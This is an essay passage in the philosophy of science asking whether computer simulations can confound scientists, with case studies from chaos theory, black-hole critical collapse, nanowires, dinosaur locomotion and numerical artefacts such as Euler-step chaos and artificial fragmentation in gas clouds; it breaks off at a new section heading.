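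He started the model close to rest. The flow soon came near one of the steady circulations and swung around it, a little more widely each time. At about step 1,650 it reversed. From then on it changed direction irregularly, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after two or more.

Lorenz explained much of this in the same paper. He proved, under general conditions, that a system which stays within limits but never settles into a repeating pattern must be unstable. Roughly, such a system keeps returning close to earlier states. If small differences stayed small, it would then do nearly what it did the last time, and so repeat itself. Since it doesn't, small differences must grow. Lorenz concluded that precise long-range forecasts of the real atmosphere may be impossible, because every observation contains some error.

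He also found a pattern in the apparent disorder. The height of each peak in Z almost exactly determines the height of the next. He idealised this relation as a rule for numbers M between 0 and 1. If M is below ½, the next value is 2M, and if M is above ½, it is 2 − 2M. The rule doubles the difference between two nearby values on the same side of ½, so a difference of 0.001 grows to the full range in about ten peaks.

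The mathematician Henri Poincaré had anticipated some of these ideas in 1908, when he wrote that very small initial differences can produce very large ones later, and gave the weather as an example. Lorenz used mathematical tools that went back to Poincaré, and he contributed a model that was easy to study and showed the effect clearly. He published his paper before the effect was called "chaos", and it aroused little interest at first, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* (2013).

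Checking the run was harder than usual because the computer rounds every number at every step and the model magnifies each rounding error. Lorenz noted that such a run must eventually repeat itself, like the Game of Life on a finite grid. Around 2000, Warwick Tucker proved with computer assistance that the equations themselves, not just their approximations, have the irregular and sensitive behaviour that Lorenz saw.

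Lorenz warned that his three equations left out too much to describe strong convection in a real fluid. They fit some other systems better, including an infrared laser that experimenters found in the 1980s, whose light pulsed irregularly in much the way the equations predict. The model's greatest practical effect has been on weather forecasting. Since 1992, forecasting centres in Europe and the United States have routinely run their models many times from slightly different starting values to see how far the forecasts diverge.

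### At the threshold of a black hole

In the 1980s, the mathematician Demetrios Christodoulou and the physicist Matthew Choptuik were both studying what Albert Einstein's 1915 equations for gravity imply for a simple kind of matter, a massless scalar field. Such a field has a single number at every point in space, and its waves carry energy at the speed of light. When a perfectly spherical shell of these waves falls inwards, it passes through the centre and spreads out again if it is weak, but collapses into a black hole if it is strong enough.

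Let p be any number that measures the strength of the shell, and p* the value at which a black hole just forms. *Critical phenomena in gravitational collapse* reports that in 1987 Christodoulou asked Choptuik whether the black hole at this threshold has a definite minimum mass or can be as small as you like. A minimum would have been a reasonable guess, since a burnt-out star collapses only if its mass exceeds a certain limit. *How to Make a Tiny Black Hole?* explains that earlier simulations had been too inaccurate to answer the question.

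Choptuik wrote a program that automatically used a finer grid wherever the field was changing sharply. He could then close in on the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of p, lowering p if a run produced a black hole and raising it if it didn't. Fifty halvings narrow the range by a factor of about a million billion.

Choptuik (1993), in *Universality and Scaling in Gravitational Collapse of a Massless Scalar Field*, reported that the mass M of the black hole has no minimum. Close to the threshold it follows the rule

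M ≈ C · (p − p*)^0.37

If p comes a thousand times closer to the threshold, the black hole becomes about 13 times lighter. The constant C depends on the shape of the starting shell, but the exponent was 0.37 for every shape he tried. Near the threshold, the field also repeated one pattern, each time about 30 times smaller and faster, and this pattern was the same for every shape.

Because of Christodoulou's question, people were prepared for either answer about the mass, but nobody had asked about a universal exponent or a repeating pattern. *Black Hole Critical Collapse in Infinite Dimensions* (2025) describes the repetition as an extra symmetry that nobody had imposed on the solutions, and *From Geometry to Numerics* (2007) calls the phenomena "completely unexpected before 1992".

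*Choptuik scaling in null coordinates* (1994) confirmed the repeating pattern with a simpler program that did not refine its grid as the original had. The pattern shrinks thirtyfold at each repetition and soon becomes smaller than the cells of any fixed grid, so a sceptic could have suspected that the unusual original program had produced it. *The spherically symmetric collapse of a massless scalar field* (1996) also confirmed the earlier results.

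The exponent reminded physicists of phase transitions such as boiling, where very different substances can share the same exponents near a critical point. By 1995 they had adapted the explanation for this to gravity. They assumed that exactly at the threshold, the field would repeat the same pattern forever on smaller and smaller scales, and that only one kind of departure from this pattern grows while all others die away. The second assumption explains why the shape of the starting shell doesn't matter.

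The exponent follows in a few steps:

1. By the time the pattern has shrunk by a factor e^τ, the growing departure has reached a size of about (p − p*) · e^(λτ), where λ is its growth rate.
2. The black hole forms when the departure is about as large as the pattern itself, so that (p − p*) · e^(λτ) ≈ 1.
3. At that moment the pattern has a size of about e^(−τ), which equals (p − p*)^(1/λ).
4. The mass of a black hole is proportional to its size, so M is proportional to (p − p*)^(1/λ).

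The exponent is therefore 1/λ. Physicists can calculate λ separately, using the equations for small disturbances. It is about 2.67, which gives an exponent of 0.37. Choptuik says in *The (Unstable) Threshold of Black Hole Formation* that researchers noticed the likeness to phase transitions in their results before they worked out the theory. Michael Reiterer and Eugene Trubowitz later gave a computer-assisted proof that Einstein's equations have a solution of the kind Choptuik found.

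The theory does not cover every kind of collapse. Without perfect symmetry, gravitational waves can form a black hole by themselves. *Twist-free axisymmetric critical collapse of a complex scalar field* (2024) reports that three research groups simulated this and agreed that the exponents do not appear to be universal. None found an exactly repeating pattern, although they could not get as close to the threshold as Choptuik did.

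No astronomer has seen any of this in nature, where a collapse would have to be very finely tuned to come near the threshold. Yet the result changed the position of at least one eminent physicist, Stephen Hawking, who had bet John Preskill and Kip Thorne that naked singularities cannot exist. At a naked singularity, gravity becomes infinitely strong, and distant observers could see it, unlike the centre of a black hole. The shrinking pattern ends in such a singularity exactly at the threshold. *Gravitational collapse of a spherical scalar field* (2023) says that Choptuik's discovery put an end to the bet in 1997. A simulation could end the bet without any observation because the question was what Einstein's theory allows.

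### A wire of gold atoms

In 1990, Uzi Landman and colleagues published simulations of a nickel tip touching a gold surface and then withdrawing. They specified the starting positions of several thousand atoms and the forces between them, and the computer used Newton's laws to move the atoms in very short time steps. The forces came from formulas that physicists had fitted to the measured properties of the metals.

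Landman's team simulated a nickel tip approaching a sheet of gold and then withdrawing. Gold atoms jumped up to the tip when it was still about 0.4 nanometres away, roughly the width of two atoms. When the tip withdrew, it pulled out a thin wire of gold, which doesn't happen when a nickel point touches gold in everyday life. *Surprised by a Nanowire* (Lenhard, 2005) quotes Landman as saying in an interview that the result amazed his team, because "gold is not supposed to do this".

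Lenhard, a philosopher of science, describes the wire as a prediction that atomic force microscopes confirmed some years later. These microscopes measure the force on a fine tip as it moves over a surface. But the 1990 paper already included such measurements. The force on a real nickel tip differed between approach and withdrawal, as it should if a neck of gold forms and stretches. These measurements supported the simulation but did not show the wire itself. By 1998, experimenters had used electron microscopes to image gold bridges only one atom thick.

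The discovery came with an explanation in familiar terms. Atoms at the surface of nickel lose more energy when they gain neighbours than atoms at the surface of gold do, so gold tends to coat nickel, much as water wets clean glass. As the tip withdraws, the neck repeatedly stretches, yields and rearranges itself into new layers. Materials scientists knew about wetting and yielding long before 1990, but they had not realised that these processes would produce a wire at this scale.

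Lenhard thinks such an explanation leaves something out. Quantum mechanics governs the atoms, but nobody can tell from its basic laws that a wire will form, because the equations are too hard to solve. He calls this a complexity barrier. The simulation gets around the barrier, but only by carrying out so many steps that nobody can follow how the laws lead to the wire. He therefore calls the model epistemically opaque, a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. He finds it remarkable that scientists can't follow the workings of something they built themselves.

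Lenhard contrasts two kinds of understanding. The physicist Richard Feynman said he understood an equation if he could work out what its solutions would be like without solving it. Landman did not understand his model in that sense, but he could change the conditions, watch the results and learn to control what happened. In another of his simulations, an oily lubricant filled a gap a few nanometres wide between two sliding surfaces. Its long molecules lined up in layers and behaved almost like a solid, which increased friction. When Landman's team made the width of the gap oscillate, the layers broke up and friction fell. Lenhard counts this ability to control a phenomenon as a practical form of understanding, though he accepts that theoretical explanations are better when they are available. He compares this practical understanding with medical research on animals, which can guide treatment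 even if nobody fully knows how the animal's body works.

In *Calculated Surprises* (2019), Lenhard extends this into a general account of simulation as a new kind of mathematical modelling. Mathematical models used to be valued for their transparency, and he argues that simulation models often give this up for results. He also stresses what he calls their plasticity. Modellers often adjust parameters until the output looks right, so the basic equations alone do not determine how a model behaves. The gold wire partly illustrates this, because its simulated forces came from fitted formulas and not directly from quantum mechanics.

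The vibrating chain and the collapsing field fit his account less well. Both models were opaque in his sense when they first produced their surprises, and physicists did explore them by changing the starting values and watching what happened. But physicists later gained understanding as well as control. Someone who knows about solitons can now say, before any run, roughly why a weakly disturbed chain will return to its starting state, and a relativist can calculate Choptuik's exponent from the growth of a single disturbance. That is the understanding Feynman asked for, and in both cases simulations helped physicists reach it. The chain's builders could trace every exchange of energy back to their rule, but for ten years, until 1965, nobody could explain why the energy returned. Whether that gap counts against Morgan's claim that models cannot confound depends on what she means by the given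 theory.

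## Can a simulation confound? The objections and the replies

Morgan argues that models cannot confound anyone because their builders know what went into them and can explain any result by tracing it back to those ingredients. Her critics have attacked both claims. Other philosophers support her conclusion, arguing that running a simulation is a way of drawing an inference, so its results cannot go beyond its premises.

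### What builders know about their own models

Many builders don't know everything that went into their model, as Parke points out. Large teams write climate models, and sometimes no single member understands all the starting conditions and rules. A scientist who works alone may run a program that someone else wrote, or use a programming language that leaves many details of the calculation to the computer.

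Some parts of a model also come from outside the theory it applies. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, and its builders use simpler formulas in place of processes that are too small or too complex to represent in them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, builders may choose the numbers in these formulas for reasons that come from neither mathematics nor theory. A modeller who traced a strange storm in the output to one of these numbers would know its source but still could not explain the storm from the laws of physics.

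Boumans made a related objection in a 2012 chapter that describes mathematics as "quasi-matter". A carpenter who picks a plank for its length also gets its grain, and a modeller who picks an equation for one of its properties gets the others too. For example, the builders of the insect model wanted a rule under which crowding slows growth, and a · X · (1 − X) is a simple one. Its graph has a hump because a very dense population leaves fewer offspring than a moderate one. Without the hump, the population could not fluctuate irregularly. Crowding also slows growth under another common rule, a · X / (1 + X), but its graph has no hump and the population always settles.

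Morgan's argument already allows for this, since it requires only that results be traceable in principle. Together, the members of a team wrote or chose every line of the program, and they can look up any line they have forgotten. Tracing a result may take many people a long time, but these objections don't show that it would fail, so a critic also has to deny that tracing a result is enough to explain it.

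### Unexpected behaviour and hidden mechanisms

Parke's more basic objection is that the distinction between surprise and confoundment seems to concern only the researchers' state of knowledge. If that alone separated experiments from simulations, the same investigation could be an experiment for one group of scientists and a simulation for another. This objection is not quite fair to Morgan, who separates experiments from models by what they are made of. But it is a good reason to ask what in the object of study itself can surprise people.

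Parke finds two sources of surprise. One is unexpected behaviour that appears during the investigation. The other is a mechanism that was in the object all along without the investigator knowing about it.

Laboratory experiments and computer simulations both produce unexpected behaviour. In three of the twelve *E. coli* populations that biologists kept in flasks, the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold. This was odd, because most mutations do harm and nothing in the flasks had changed. The biologists explained it with genetics they already knew, so in Morgan's terms it was a mere surprise. A gene that stops a cell from repairing its DNA can spread if it shares a cell with a helpful mutation, because these bacteria pass on all their genes together. Parke's example from computing is a population of digital organisms that kept adapting after its builders thought they had made adaptation impossible.

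Her example of a hidden mechanism comes from Barbara McClintock's research into what causes the patterns on maize plants. McClintock found that a gene involved in the mottled pattern also made chromosomes break, and while studying the breaks she discovered that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another. Biologists had believed that genes' positions were fixed, although the moving genes had been in the maize all along.

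Parke thinks that simulations can contain hidden mechanisms "of a sort". In Sugarscape, simulated individuals live on a grid whose cells hold different amounts of sugar. At each step, an individual looks around, moves to the nearest cell with the most sugar and uses some up. These rules produce migrations, an upper limit on the population and a distribution of wealth like those in real societies. Joshua Epstein, one of the model's creators, wrote that people who see these familiar patterns sometimes ask what is surprising about them. He answered that the surprise is how little it takes to produce them.

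But Epstein found out what his rules do when many agents follow them together, whereas McClintock found a process that was missing from everyone's rules. Parke concedes much of this difference, allowing that studies of material things arguably put scientists in a much better position to find hidden mechanisms at the level of molecules, atoms or individuals. Morgan thinks finding such mechanisms is an important part of what experiments are for.

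Even so, learning that simple rules can produce a pattern may change how people explain the world. The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation represents residents as counters of two colours on a chessboard, with each resident preferring to have some neighbours of their own colour. Schelling found that even mild preferences led to marked segregation. A segregated city was therefore not proof of strong prejudice, though the model could not show which cause was at work in a particular city.

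### The dinosaur that had to stiffen its legs

Currie (2017), in *The Argument from Surprise*, first strengthens Morgan's argument. To explain why a simulation gave a certain output, scientists need only facts about the program, not its target. To explain an experimental result, they need facts about the kind of thing they have in the laboratory, and those facts may be unknown. Builders puzzled by an output therefore re-examine their program, whereas scientists puzzled by an experiment may have to re-examine their theory of the world. This version of the argument works however little the builders know, because any facts they lack are still facts about the program.

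Currie nevertheless rejects the conclusion. He argues that an investigation can be productively surprising if it meets two conditions. Its results must be able to conflict with what people have reason to expect, and those expectations must concern a wide range of subjects. A typing error that crashes a program may conflict with its author's expectations, but those expectations concern only that program.

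His example is a simulation of *Argentinosaurus*, a plant-eating dinosaur and one of the largest land animals ever. In 2013 the zoologist William Sellers and colleagues built a computer model from a laser scan of a reconstructed skeleton. They estimated the animal's weight at about 83 tonnes and added muscles. They did not program a way of walking. The computer tried many patterns of muscle activity and kept improving the ones that moved the animal forward best.

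An animal as large as the simulated dinosaur should have trouble walking. If an animal doubles in length, width and height, its weight increases eightfold. The force of its muscles depends on their cross-section, which increases only fourfold, so each square centimetre of muscle has to carry twice as much. The simulated dinosaur did walk, at about two metres a second, but the team had to restrict how far its joints could bend. A muscle that moves a joint through a smaller angle can have shorter fibres. If the fibres are half as long, the same volume of muscle has twice the cross-section and can pull twice as hard.

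In French and Murphy's summary of Currie's account, the result was unexpected and prompted the investigators to reconsider their explanation of the animal's movement. It also meets his second condition, because the relation between size, muscle and joints matters for every large land animal. But mistaken estimates could also have caused the surprise. If the real animal weighed much less than 83 tonnes, it may not have needed such stiff legs, and scientists can't check this by observing a living one. The simulation gave them a reason to re-examine their beliefs about large animals, but they needed other evidence to decide which to change.

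Currie answers the strengthened argument by arguing that a simulation's success in validation also needs explaining. Facts about the program cannot by themselves explain why the output agrees with the target. For instance, Newton's laws and the size of the box explain why Alder and Wainwright's simulated crystals melted. But to explain why plastic spheres in a liquid crystallise at similar densities, physicists also have to say something about the spheres, such as that they hardly attract one another.

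A defender of Morgan can accept this and point out that somebody had to observe the plastic spheres. Once scientists compare a simulation with observations, any failure to explain the match is partly a failure to explain the observations. Currie agrees that simulation gives scientists no contact with new empirical results. He describes it as a way of "filling out, making explicit, and probing" ideas they already have. He thinks simulations and experiments can both surprise people productively, but that the surprises have different sources.

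### What counts as the given theory

Confoundment, in Morgan's sense, is relative to a given theory, and French and Murphy argue that much depends on which theory one counts as given. They show this with cases in which nobody ran an experiment or a program.

Galileo argued against Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster by imagining a light ball tied to a heavy one. On Aristotle's view, the light ball should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy ball alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy ball, so it should also fall faster. If the given theory is Aristotle's, it cannot explain why it is false, but if it includes Galileo's whole argument, it already contains the explanation.

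Their main case is Einstein's derivation in 1905 of the formula E = mc². It goes roughly like this:

1. A body at rest sends out two equal flashes of light in opposite directions. Together they carry away an energy L, and the body stays at rest.
2. For someone moving past at speed v, the theory of relativity gives the two flashes a slightly larger total energy, L / √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light.
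3. The body's energy of motion, as measured by this observer, has therefore fallen by the difference between the two amounts. If v is small, the difference is about ½ · (L/c²) · v².
4. A slowly moving body of mass m has an energy of motion of ½ · m · v². The body's speed relative to the observer has not changed, so its mass must have fallen by L/c².

Later critics found a flaw in Einstein's derivation, but the formula is correct. The physicist Lise Meitner heard him present the result in Salzburg in 1909. More than fifty years later, she wrote that it had been so new and surprising that she still remembered the lecture very well. By then, she and Otto Frisch had used the formula to explain nuclear fission.

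Einstein's paper was only three pages long, so losing track of the steps can't explain why its result surprised people. Physicists had already linked mass and energy for electromagnetic radiation, and one of them had derived a formula that differed from Einstein's only by a numerical factor. French and Murphy think the surprise was that Einstein derived the link from general principles about space and time. Whether the result was confounding depends on which theory is taken as given. It was not confounding given special relativity, from which the formula follows, but it was given the electromagnetic picture of the world that physicists then held. French and Murphy prefer to call it a productive surprise, and would reserve "confoundment" for surprising new phenomena.

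A sceptic could object that this makes confoundment too easy to find, because any result is inexplicable within a theory that lacks the necessary premises. But Morgan's examples suggest a fair way to choose the theory. She describes results that confounded economists, so the given theory is presumably the one that most people in the field accepted at the time. In 1905, most physicists did not yet accept special relativity, which was a few months old.

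This case has another weakness as a guide to simulations, because Einstein's premises were new, whereas people who build a simulation usually start from accepted ones. The vibrating chain is a better test. Every physicist accepted Newton's laws, and nobody doubted that Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou had applied them correctly. The run derived the energy's return to the first mode years before anyone could explain it. The table compares the chain with the low prices in Chamberlin's classroom market.

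| What counts as explaining the result | The chain in 1955 | Chamberlin's low prices in 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving it from accepted rules | Yes, by running the program | No |
| Understanding why it happens | No | No |

A fully specified model can't confound anyone if deriving a result is enough to explain it, because each run derives its own result. But if an explanation has to provide understanding, then the chain did confound physicists for ten years.

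A defender might reply that physicists eventually explained the chain without changing any law of nature. But the same is true of some experimental results that plainly baffled people. In 1911 experimenters discovered superconductivity, in which a metal loses all its electrical resistance at very low temperatures. By about 1930 physicists had the quantum laws that govern electrons in metals, but they could not explain superconductivity until 1957. It would be odd to say that superconductivity stopped confounding physicists around 1930 because its explanation followed from laws they already had.

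### Simulations as arguments

Philosophers who want to count derivation as explanation can appeal to the argument view, on which running a simulation means drawing an inference from its built-in assumptions. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, adapted this view from John Norton's claim that thought experiments are arguments.

Beisbart's example is a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling on a thread and swings like a pendulum. He includes friction and a regular push. Without them, and with a thread one metre long, the simulation amounts to this argument:

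1. At the start, the thread is at an angle of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the vertical.
2. At the start, the gum is at rest.
3. In each hundredth of a second, the angle changes by 0.01 times the speed at which it was changing.
4. In each hundredth of a second, that speed changes by −0.098 times the sine of the angle.
5. So after two hundredths of a second, the angle is 0.4995 radians and is shrinking at 0.094 radians a second.

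The first four lines are premises, and the fifth follows from them. Beisbart claims that for every simulation there is an argument like this that justifies the result equally well, so in principle scientists could do without the computer. He also claims that a run carries out this argument.

The second claim sounds strange, because during the run neither the scientist nor the computer consciously reasons through the steps. Beisbart answers that the two form a single thinking system. He takes the idea from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who held that if a man always looks up an address in his notebook, the notebook helps make up his belief about the address. Beisbart grants that his claim may require stretching the notion of reasoning a little.

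The first claim matters more for Morgan, and rounding creates a problem for it. A computer that adds 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ may return 10¹⁰. The printed numbers are therefore not exactly what the premises imply, so Beisbart weakens the conclusion to say that the angle is approximately the printed one. That works for a gently swinging pendulum, but he notes that with friction and some settings of the push, the motion is chaotic. Small rounding errors then grow, as they did in Lorenz's weather model, and after enough steps the printed angle may be far from the one the premises imply.

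Beisbart could weaken the conclusion further, to the claim only that the pendulum keeps swinging irregularly. But then someone has to show that the exact equations have this property as well as the rounded ones. For Lorenz's three equations, nobody proved this until Tucker did in about 2000. So it is sometimes mathematically difficult to show that a simulation's results follow from its assumptions. This doesn't refute the argument view, since scientists who trust such a run do assume that the result follows. But they may have good evidence for this long before anyone can prove it.

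### Whether the output can be new

Beisbart thinks that scientists can learn something new from a simulation even if it is an argument, in the sense that they did not believe the result before. But he and Norton distinguish between inferring, which thought experiments and simulations allow, and discovering, which takes an experiment. On their view, a simulation yields knowledge of the world only if somebody has put that knowledge into its assumptions.

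Jebeile (2017), in *Computer Simulation, Experiment, and Novelty*, objects to the standard behind such views, that knowledge is new only if the available theory did not already contain it, even implicitly. By this standard, she argues, most successful experiments add nothing new either. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, but the Standard Model had already predicted it. Experiments would produce new knowledge only when they contradicted a theory, which rarely happens.

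Jebeile suggests a "first time" criterion instead. A simulation or an experiment provides new knowledge if people obtain it for the first time and it adds something relevant to what they already know. This fits the way scientists talk, and it treats the two methods alike. If someone repeats a well-known experiment or reruns an old program, the result isn't new.

Her example of the Higgs boson is less convincing than it looks. Physicists had a theory that implied the particle's existence, but they did not know that this part of the theory was true until they found the particle. The theory also did not predict the particle's mass. People who say that a simulation cannot go beyond its code can therefore accept that the experiment was informative, as long as they compare results with what people already knew rather than with everything an untested theory implies.

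Wendy Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, uses this stricter comparison. She counts knowledge as genuinely new to a person only if what they already knew did not justify it. Someone who knows that they are 1.8 metres tall and weigh 75.5 kilograms, and knows the formula for body mass index, gains no genuinely new knowledge by working out that theirs is 23.3. Parker accepts that a model contains no information beyond its assumptions, but she argues that people can still gain genuinely new knowledge from it, because the assumptions may rest on evidence that those people don't have.

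Parker imagines a meteorologist, Sam, who knows that a forecasting system has nearly always been right about summer temperatures in his city. It predicts 41°C in two days. Sam has not seen the weather observations behind the forecast and does not know the details of how the model handles clouds. If he comes to know that a heatwave is coming, that knowledge is new to him. She compares this to a patient who learns from a pathologist that a tumour is harmless. The patient has never seen the medical evidence, but the report shows that it exists.

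Parker's other example is an astrophysicist, Sarah, who wonders why the orbits of icy bodies beyond Neptune share a certain feature. Sarah writes a program based on Newton's law of gravity, adds an imaginary planet and finds that such a planet would produce the feature. She already had good reason to accept all the premises that imply this result, so it is not genuinely new in Parker's sense, though it may be valuable and news to her.

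The distinction helps with models written by teams. The team is in Sarah's position, because its members have supplied all the assumptions between them. But each member is partly in Sam's position, because the others supplied assumptions whose evidence that member has never seen. So every builder can learn something they could not have worked out from what they knew, even though the output does not go beyond the code.

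According to Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms, whose 2013 work Jebeile draws on, scientists who know very little about a subject have to explore it with experiments and observations, because they have no theory on which to base a simulation. When they have a theory, a simulation can provide new knowledge, but that knowledge is less likely to be surprising. Barberousse and Vorms make an exception for computer studies of chaos. They may still be underestimating simulations, since the vibrating chain surprised people by being more orderly than they expected, and Choptuik's exponent came from a theory that was nearly eighty years old.

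### Whether a simulation can refute its own theory

Jebeile thinks simulations and experiments usually produce new knowledge in the same circumstances, but she agrees with Morgan that only an experiment can confound a scientist. Her example is Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895. He was studying electrical discharges in a shielded tube when he noticed that a screen some distance away was glowing, which nothing in the available theory explained. She also thinks only an experiment or observation can refute a theory, citing a gas cloud called VirgoHI21 as an example.

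Astronomers at first took the gas cloud VirgoHI21 for a starless galaxy as massive as the Milky Way, which their theory did not allow. The cloud is part of a long trail of gas behind an ordinary galaxy, so Pierre-Alain Duc and colleagues suspected that it was debris. They simulated another galaxy flying past at about 1,000 kilometres a second. About 750 million years after the simulated encounter, the gas it had pulled out formed a trail much like the one astronomers had seen. On this account, VirgoHI21 was never a galaxy and does not contradict the theory.

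Jebeile asks what would have happened if the simulation had failed to produce the cloud. The astrophysicists would have tried other encounters, then questioned the model's simplifications, and only then doubted the theory. Even then, as in Beisbart's example of the cosmologist, the observation would have contradicted the theory, and the simulation would only have helped to test possible explanations.

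But scientists also hold beliefs about what their theories imply, and a simulation can refute those beliefs without any observation. For example, the simulation of the vibrating chain counted strongly against Fermi's expectation that the energy would soon spread evenly. In practice, such beliefs can matter as much as a theory's laws. Physicists had relied on beliefs like Fermi's when they applied statistical mechanics, so giving them up changed what they expected of real materials.

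### What each side has to give up

Morgan's defenders can maintain that no simulation ever confounds anyone if they count every derivation as an explanation. But then they can't call a profession confounded just because it is at a loss to understand something, which is how Morgan used the word when she described economists' reaction to preference reversals. They would also have to say that superconductivity did not confound physicists in the 1930s and 1940s, if it already followed from the quantum laws. If they keep Morgan's ordinary use of the word, they have to accept that the chain confounded its builders.

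In that case they can still defend a narrower claim. An experiment can show that a theory lacks something or that one of its laws is false, which a simulation based on the theory cannot do alone. Beisbart's example of the ether and Jebeile's example of X-rays both support this claim. It may be enough for Morgan's purpose of defending experiments to economists.

The critics cannot maintain that simulations and experiments can surprise people in all the same ways. If someone had simulated maize in the 1940s with every gene fixed in place, no run would have shown a gene moving. The productive surprises described by Currie and by French and Murphy are real and valuable, but they include more than confoundment, so an example does not by itself show that a model can confound.

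People puzzled by a simulation also have an advantage that McClintock lacked, because they know the source of the puzzle is in the program, its starting values or the machine that runs it. But the program may differ from the one they think they wrote.

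## When the surprise comes from an error or a gap in the specification

Builders usually produce several versions of a model. A physicist studying a gas cloud may turn her idea of how the gas behaves into equations. She then approximates the equations with a step-by-step rule, writes code for that rule, and runs it on a machine that uses numbers of limited length. Only the code as the machine executes it fully determines the output. Her expectations usually come from the original idea and the equations, so a result may surprise her because she did not specify what she thought she had.

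### From the intended model to the machine

The equations may leave out something that everyone took for granted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. Physicists supplied a well-tested formula for the forces between atoms. The program reached a very low energy by putting every atom at the same point, which nobody had meant to allow but the formula did not rule out.

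Code can also implement correct equations incorrectly. When Karl Sims simulated jumping creatures in the 1990s, a bug in his collision code threw them into the air when the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way.

Even correct code may not carry out the calculation it appears to describe. Lorenz's idealised rule for the peaks in his model turns M into 2M, or into 2 − 2M if M is above ½. Starting from 0.1, the rule gives 0.2, then alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever. On an ordinary computer, it gives 0 from step 56 onwards. Computers store fractions in binary, and the usual format replaces 0.1 with a very close fraction, an odd number divided by 2⁵⁵. This is the only rounding, and the computer does every later step exactly. Each step halves the denominator, so after 55 steps the number is 1, and the next step turns it into 0.

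A study announced by the University of Amsterdam (2019) found that digital computers cannot reliably reproduce the behaviour of chaotic systems, and that the errors may not be obvious even in very simple systems. Philosophers have written a great deal about models whose results change drastically after a small change to the starting values or the equations. *Numerical instability and dynamical systems* (Ardourel and Jebeile, 2021) argues that philosophers have rather overlooked instability that comes from the numerical method.

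### Chaos from long steps

A stepwise approximation can add behaviour that the equation lacks. Suppose an ecologist studies bacteria, which breed all the time and not in seasons. She writes

dN/dt = N · (1 − N)

where N is the population as a fraction of what its surroundings can support. The exact solution rises smoothly towards 1. To compute it, she uses Euler's method, which treats the rate of growth as constant during each step of length h:

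N(next) = N + h · N · (1 − N)

The table compares the exact solution with two runs, one with short steps and one with long steps.

| Time | Exact solution | h = 0.29 | h = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2.9 | 0.669 | 0.637 | 0.361 |
| 5.8 | 0.973 | 0.979 | 1.030 |
| 8.7 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.940 |
| 11.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.103 |
| 14.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.774 |
| 17.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.281 |
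| 20.3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.236 |

With long steps, the population overshoots and then crashes. If we write X for hN/(1 + h), Euler's rule becomes

X(next) = (1 + h) · X · (1 − X)

This is the insect model with a = 1 + h, so a step of 2.9 gives a = 3.9. The crash is a real consequence of a model with separate seasons, but these bacteria have no seasons, so here it comes only from the program's time step.

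Lorenz examined this problem in *Computational chaos* (1989). Long steps save computing time, which makes them tempting in weather models with many variables. Masaya Yamaguti and Hiroshi Matano had proved in 1979 that Euler's method turns some equations in one variable chaotic. *Euler's finite difference scheme and chaos in R^n* (1982) extends this result to several variables. If a system has two resting states of a suitable kind, the method is chaotic for every step above a certain length. Maeda (1995), in *Euler's Discretization Revisited*, showed that the method can also produce chaos from an equation with a single resting state to which every solution returns, and gave an example in which the approximation stays chaotic however short the steps are.

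The chaos in Lorenz's three equations for convection is not an artefact of this kind. In *Long-Time Computability of the Lorenz System*, Kehlet and Logg computed a reference solution up to time 1,000 and proved how fast rounding errors can grow in it.

### Gas clouds that broke apart

Stars form when clouds of cold gas collapse under their own gravity. Because so many young stars have companions, astronomers suspected that collapsing clouds often break into pieces that become separate stars. But Sigalotti (2001) says in *Protostellar collapse models of prolate molecular cloud cores* that this idea rested only on simulations. In simulations of one much-studied case, a rotating cloud with the Sun's mass had broken up into two or four young stars.

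Truelove, Klein and colleagues (1997), in *The Jeans condition*, showed that the computing method could produce such fragments by itself. Gravity pulls a dense patch of gas together, while pressure pushes it apart. Gravity wins if the patch is larger than the Jeans length,

λ = c · √(π / (G · ρ))

where c is the speed of sound in the gas, G is the gravitational constant and ρ is the density. If gas becomes a hundred times denser at a constant temperature, its Jeans length falls to a tenth.

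The program divides space into cells and calculates how gas moves between them. This introduces small errors in the density, each about as wide as a cell. While the cells are much smaller than the Jeans length, pressure smooths the errors out. But the Jeans length shrinks as the cloud collapses. If the cells stay the same size, these accidental patches eventually become wide enough for gravity to pull more gas into them, and the simulated cloud breaks up. Truelove and colleagues called this artificial fragmentation. They found that they could avoid it by keeping

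J = width of a cell / Jeans length ≤ 0.25

so that at least four cells fit into every Jeans length.

This condition is hard to meet. *Gravitational Collapse and Fragmentation in Molecular Clouds with Adaptive Mesh Refinement Hydrodynamics*, by Klein, Fisher and colleagues, reports that density increased ten-million-fold during the collapse. Over that range the Jeans length shrinks by a factor of about 3,200. Making every cell that much narrower would multiply the number of cells by more than 30 billion, so the program added finer cells only where the gas had become dense.

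Truelove and colleagues also diagnosed the error in an older kind of calculation. In a real cloud, the gas eventually becomes opaque and heats up, which slows the runaway collapse. Many published simulations had instead slowed it with artificial viscosity, an invented friction whose strength depends on the size of the cells. The team found that this friction led to serious violations of their condition. They then removed the small irregularity that such simulations usually include at the start to make the cloud break up. The cloud still broke into fragments much like the earlier ones, so numerical errors were enough to produce them.

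When the team kept the irregularity and met the condition, the cloud collapsed into a single thin filament. Inutsuka and Miyama had predicted this mathematically in 1992. Sigalotti, who used a different program and clouds twice as long as they were wide, also got filaments that did not break up.

These results did not show that real clouds stay in one piece, because all the simulations kept the gas at a constant temperature. Sigalotti suggested that gradual heating might slow the collapse enough for a filament to break up. Klein, Fisher and McKee's *Fragmentation and Star Formation in Turbulent Cores* simulated turbulent clouds that heated up, using simulations that met the resolution condition. The clouds usually broke up if the turbulent motions were about as fast as sound or faster. Clouds may therefore break up as they did in the older simulations, but the artificial fragments were not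 evidence of this.

### Programs that met the wrong goal

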